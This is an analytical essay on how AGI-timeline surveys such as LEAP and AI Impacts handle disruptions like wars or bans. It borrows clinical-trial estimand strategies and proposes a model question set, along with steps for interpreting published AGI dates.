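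The remaining 20% is harder to interpret because it mixes derailment with technical failure and disagreement among the panelists. Removing derailments would leave the median at 2057 if none of the 20% is derailment, but would move it back to 2050 if all of it is, assuming AGI in those futures would otherwise have come on the same schedule as in the rest. The published answers don't show where the median would fall between those dates. One more survey question asking panelists how much of their remaining probability was due to disruption would have made this much clearer.

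### What if the panel doesn't survive?

The LEAP question depends on a vote, so someone has to keep a panel running until AGI arrives or the century ends. The institute has planned monthly surveys through 2028. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the experts who answered the first survey were 37 years old on average, so they would be about 112 in 2100.

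A war that ended AI research might also end the panel, but that would matter little for the question, because AGI would not have arrived and no majority would have said that it had. A panel that lost its funding in 2035, ten years before somebody built AGI, would be a bigger problem. A respondent who read the question literally would include that future in the 20%, even though nothing had disrupted AI research.

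*Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a similar problem with a betting contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the exchange resolved the contract as No because the rules named the US Department of Defense as the source, and the department wouldn't confirm the launch. Gil recommends fall-back criteria for sources that disappear. For LEAP, this could be as simple as naming another institution to appoint new judges.

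### A vote share that became a probability

Careful wording doesn't help much if it is dropped when the answers are reported, as has already happened with LEAP. In the first LEAP survey, in summer 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match when the time came. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. The November report presented this predicted share as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

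Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared the mistake to reading a forecast that Joe Biden would get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that he would win. Bouchard also noticed that a second qualifier was missing in places, namely that panelists would be choosing the closest of three scenarios, which need not have come true.

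The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through an example of how far a forecaster's probability for an outcome can be from their probability that a panel will vote for it. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would call it "rapid" 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it didn't. Their probability that "rapid" wins the vote should then be 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2), well above their own 23%. Their best guess at the share of votes could be a third number.

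By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that experts predict 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But the correction can't fix answers from people who misread the question. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it, and titotal suspects that many others did too, because the description of the scenarios ran to three and a half pages and didn't end with a reminder of what respondents were supposed to estimate. A copy of the report with the original wording is still online.

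The institute reasonably asked about votes because it can count them and score the forecasts, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. titotal suggested also asking for the plain probability of each scenario and using the vote only for scoring. That would suit the AGI question too.

In its heading for the 2026 AGI result, the institute says that a majority of experts think AGI will come this century and gives 2050 as the median date. It mentions the 80% condition and the panel's vote only in the text below. In a footnote, it also describes AGI as beating "top human performance", although the survey set the bar at the 90th percentile of professionals. Journalists will almost certainly leave out these details too, since the institute that wrote the question already has.

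### What drug regulators do about interruptions

Medical researchers have a similar problem. In a trial of a heart drug, some patients stop taking it, some start taking another drug as well, and some die of cancer. The result depends on how the researchers count those patients in the analysis.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common guidelines for drug regulators. Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) calls these interruptions "intercurrent events" and requires researchers to decide in advance how to handle each one. Each of the five strategies it describes has a rough equivalent in AGI forecasting. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which AGI has even odds of arriving by 2047 if nothing can stop research, and there is a 2% annual risk of permanent derailment.

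| Strategy | What the researchers do about the event | Equivalent for AGI | Chance of AGI by 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | Estimate what would have happened without it | Suppose somebody prevents every derailment | 50% |
| Composite | Make it part of the outcome, for example as a failure | Count a derailment as "no AGI" | 41% |
| While on treatment | Count only what happened before it | Count AGI only if it comes before any derailment | 41% |
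| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would never have it | Look only at futures in which AGI comes before any derailment | 69% |
| Treatment policy | Ignore it and use the final result | Keep waiting for AGI through any interruption | 47%, if each derailment lasts only five years |

The AI Impacts instruction is closest to the hypothetical strategy, but ICH would probably consider it too vague. Researchers who use this strategy have to say what scenario they are imagining. For instance, "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that there is none to take or that the patient doesn't need any. A world without a ban on AI is ambiguous in the same way.

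The scenario can also include some disruption. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *tteICE*, a guide to software for such trials, describe a version that lowers the risk of the event in treated patients to its level in the control group. Survey designers could similarly ask respondents to assume that wars, crashes and new laws will be about as common as they were over the past 30 years. Respondents would then leave out an unusual political reaction to AI without having to imagine a world with no wars.

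*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much of the ICH scheme, including its use of hypothetical scenarios that could never occur, such as patients continuing to take a drug despite serious side effects. Decades without a major war or a ban may be just as unrealistic, and no government can choose them. The paper also corrects a common confusion, similar to the one about AGI dates, between the effect a drug would have if everyone took it as instructed and its effect among the patients who actually did. The two can differ because those patients may have been healthier to begin with.

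Researchers can interpret the same strategy name differently. Deng and colleagues treat "while on treatment" as the chance that the outcome comes first, which gives the unconditional 41% in the table. Hernán and colleagues think that when the event is death, the same strategy amounts to supposing that deaths could be prevented, which would give 50%. An AGI survey should therefore describe its chosen strategy in ordinary words.

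Another habit from clinical trials would be easy to copy. When a result applies only to some patients, a second number is published with it. ICH recommends this for results about a principal stratum, where the second number is the share of patients who belong to that stratum. In the AGI example the share is 59%, and multiplying it by 69% gives the original 41%. LEAP's 80% serves the same purpose for its 2050 figure.

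The other is to treat events differently depending on whether AI progress causes them. *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) describes trials in which researchers count an event as part of the outcome if the treatment probably caused it, and otherwise suppose that it didn't happen. Survey designers could likewise tell respondents to account for bans and accidents that AI progress provokes, but to ignore an unrelated pandemic. AI researchers may know something useful about those bans and accidents, but they have no special knowledge of pandemics.

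ICH also separates events that happen to patients from data that go missing because the trial has ended. For LEAP, a war that stops AI research would be an event, while a panel running out of money would cause missing data.

### A model set of questions

The set below borrows LEAP's definition of AGI, but drops the requirements that AGI be on sale and that a panel recognise it.

1. AGI means an AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. It arrives when such a system exists, even if people confirm this only later.
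2. Counting everything that could speed AI up, slow it down or stop it, what is the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2100?
3. A disruption is any of the following, if it keeps worldwide AI progress below half of today's pace for at least two years: a war, a law or treaty, a voluntary slowdown by AI companies, a collapse in investment, an accident or attack involving AI, or a pandemic or other disaster. Which will come first, up to the end of 2060? Divide 100% between AGI, each of the six disruptions, and none of these.
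4. Suppose somebody prevents all six kinds of disruption, and AGI is otherwise exactly as hard to build as you now think. What are your answers to question 2?
5. An accelerant is any of the following, if it keeps worldwide AI progress above twice today's pace for at least a year or until AGI arrives: AI doing AI research, a government crash programme, or a surge in private investment. What is the chance that one begins before AGI and before the end of 2060? If none does, but disruptions are still possible, what are your answers to question 2?
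6. If a disruption stops AI research, these questions stay open. A deadline that passes without AGI counts as No, whatever the reason. If the organisers can no longer judge the outcome, a named university will appoint people who can.

Question 2 comes before the list of disasters so that the list doesn't influence respondents' answers, though they should be free to go back and change them. The question uses fixed years so that someone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive can still answer it.

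Asking what comes first prevents double counting. If a war causes a depression, the respondent assigns that future only to the war. Organisers can also check whether respondents understood the questions, because the share given to AGI in question 3 can't exceed the chance of AGI by 2060 in question 2. They could exclude contradictory answers, as Murphy and colleagues already do when someone's 25% estimate is higher than their median.

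LEAP's panelists have already answered questions on many of these subjects, but in different months. The eighth survey covered factors that might enable or block AGI by 2040. The fourth, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI speeding up AI research. The ninth covered catastrophes and government restrictions on new models. LEAP lacks a question that connects those events to the date of AGI.

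The catastrophe rule avoids annulling the question, which would make the forecast conditional again. It can't solve the problem Gil sums up as "dead people can't get paid", but LEAP's experts have less to gain from ignoring extinction than a trader does, because they receive a fixed fee for each survey as well as a chance at accuracy prizes.

The results of questions 2 and 4 would also fit in one sentence, which with the numbers from the earlier example would be "a 41% chance of AGI by 2047, or 50% if nothing disrupts the research". A journalist could still quote only half of it, but leaving out a number by accident is harder than leaving out a subordinate clause.

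### What the extra questions would cost

A respondent would have to supply 21 numbers, compared with three for the AI Impacts question about HLMI. That is a lot for busy people. A LEAP survey has five or six questions, but the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to Murphy and colleagues. Although the institute pays experts about $167 per survey, the number who finished fell by 23% between the first survey and the second. It fell by only 4% after that, so some of those who dropped out early had probably never meant to stay.

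Tired respondents also give worse answers. Connacher Murphy of the LEAP team made this point in reply to Bouchard, arguing that survey writers have to balance completeness against brevity. The misread question about scenarios supports Murphy, because its length probably contributed to the confusion.

A paid panel could reasonably answer the full set once a year. A mass survey like AI Impacts' should probably ask only questions 2 and 4, which require eight numbers. The difference between a person's answers to the two questions is the effect of disruption on their forecast. If there is room for only one question, the plain forecast is the better choice because most readers want it, although the no-disruption version would allow comparison with older surveys.

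Another way to save time is to divide the work. AI researchers could answer question 4, and superforecasters, who have a record of predicting wars and elections, could answer question 3. But the risk of disruption depends on how fast AI progresses, so the superforecasters would need to give separate answers for fast and slow progress. LEAP's ninth survey suggests that the speed of progress matters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow.

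### How to read a date that somebody has already published

Most published dates come from questions that lack these features, so the reader has to supply what is missing.

1. Find the condition. It is usually in the questionnaire or the resolution rules, and often absent from the abstract and the headline. Besides the word "assume", look for "if AGI arrives", a scale that ends on a fixed date, a promise to cancel the question, or a note that the researchers set aside answers of "never".
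2. Identify the kind of forecast. If respondents assumed no disruption, the date is probably a disruption-removed one. If they assumed that AGI arrives, as in LEAP, multiply by the chance that it does, and don't subtract anything more for derailment, because the remainder already includes it. If a war or a ban would simply make the answer No, the forecast is already unconditional and needs no correction.
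3. Add a derailment estimate to a disruption-removed forecast. Use a low one and a high one, and correct the probability for a fixed year before trying to move the median. For the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the tournament superforecasters' 0.12% a year turns a 50% chance by 2047 into 49%, and a 2% annual risk turns it into 41%. Someone who thinks that fast progress will provoke bans or wars should go lower.
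4. Check what the forecast assumes about accelerants. A respondent who pictured business as usual may have left out AI's contribution to AI research, and correcting only for disruption would then push a date that was already too late even later.
5. Report a range, and say what it covers. "Between 41% and 49% by 2047, allowing for disruption but not for the survey's age" is clumsy but accurate. A corrected median would be less informative, since the same two estimates of risk put it anywhere from about 2047 to 2061.
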